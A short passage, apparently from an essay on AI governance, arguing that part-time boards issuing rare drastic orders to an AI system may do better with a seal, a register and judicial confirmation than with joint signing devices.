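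Joint signatures are also awkward for bodies that rarely issue orders. A part-time board that issues one drastic order every three years would have to maintain signing devices that its members had forgotten how to use. It might do better with a seal, a register and a requirement that a judge confirm the order before the AI system acts. The judge would need a signing key, but courts can spread the cost of supporting it across many boards.
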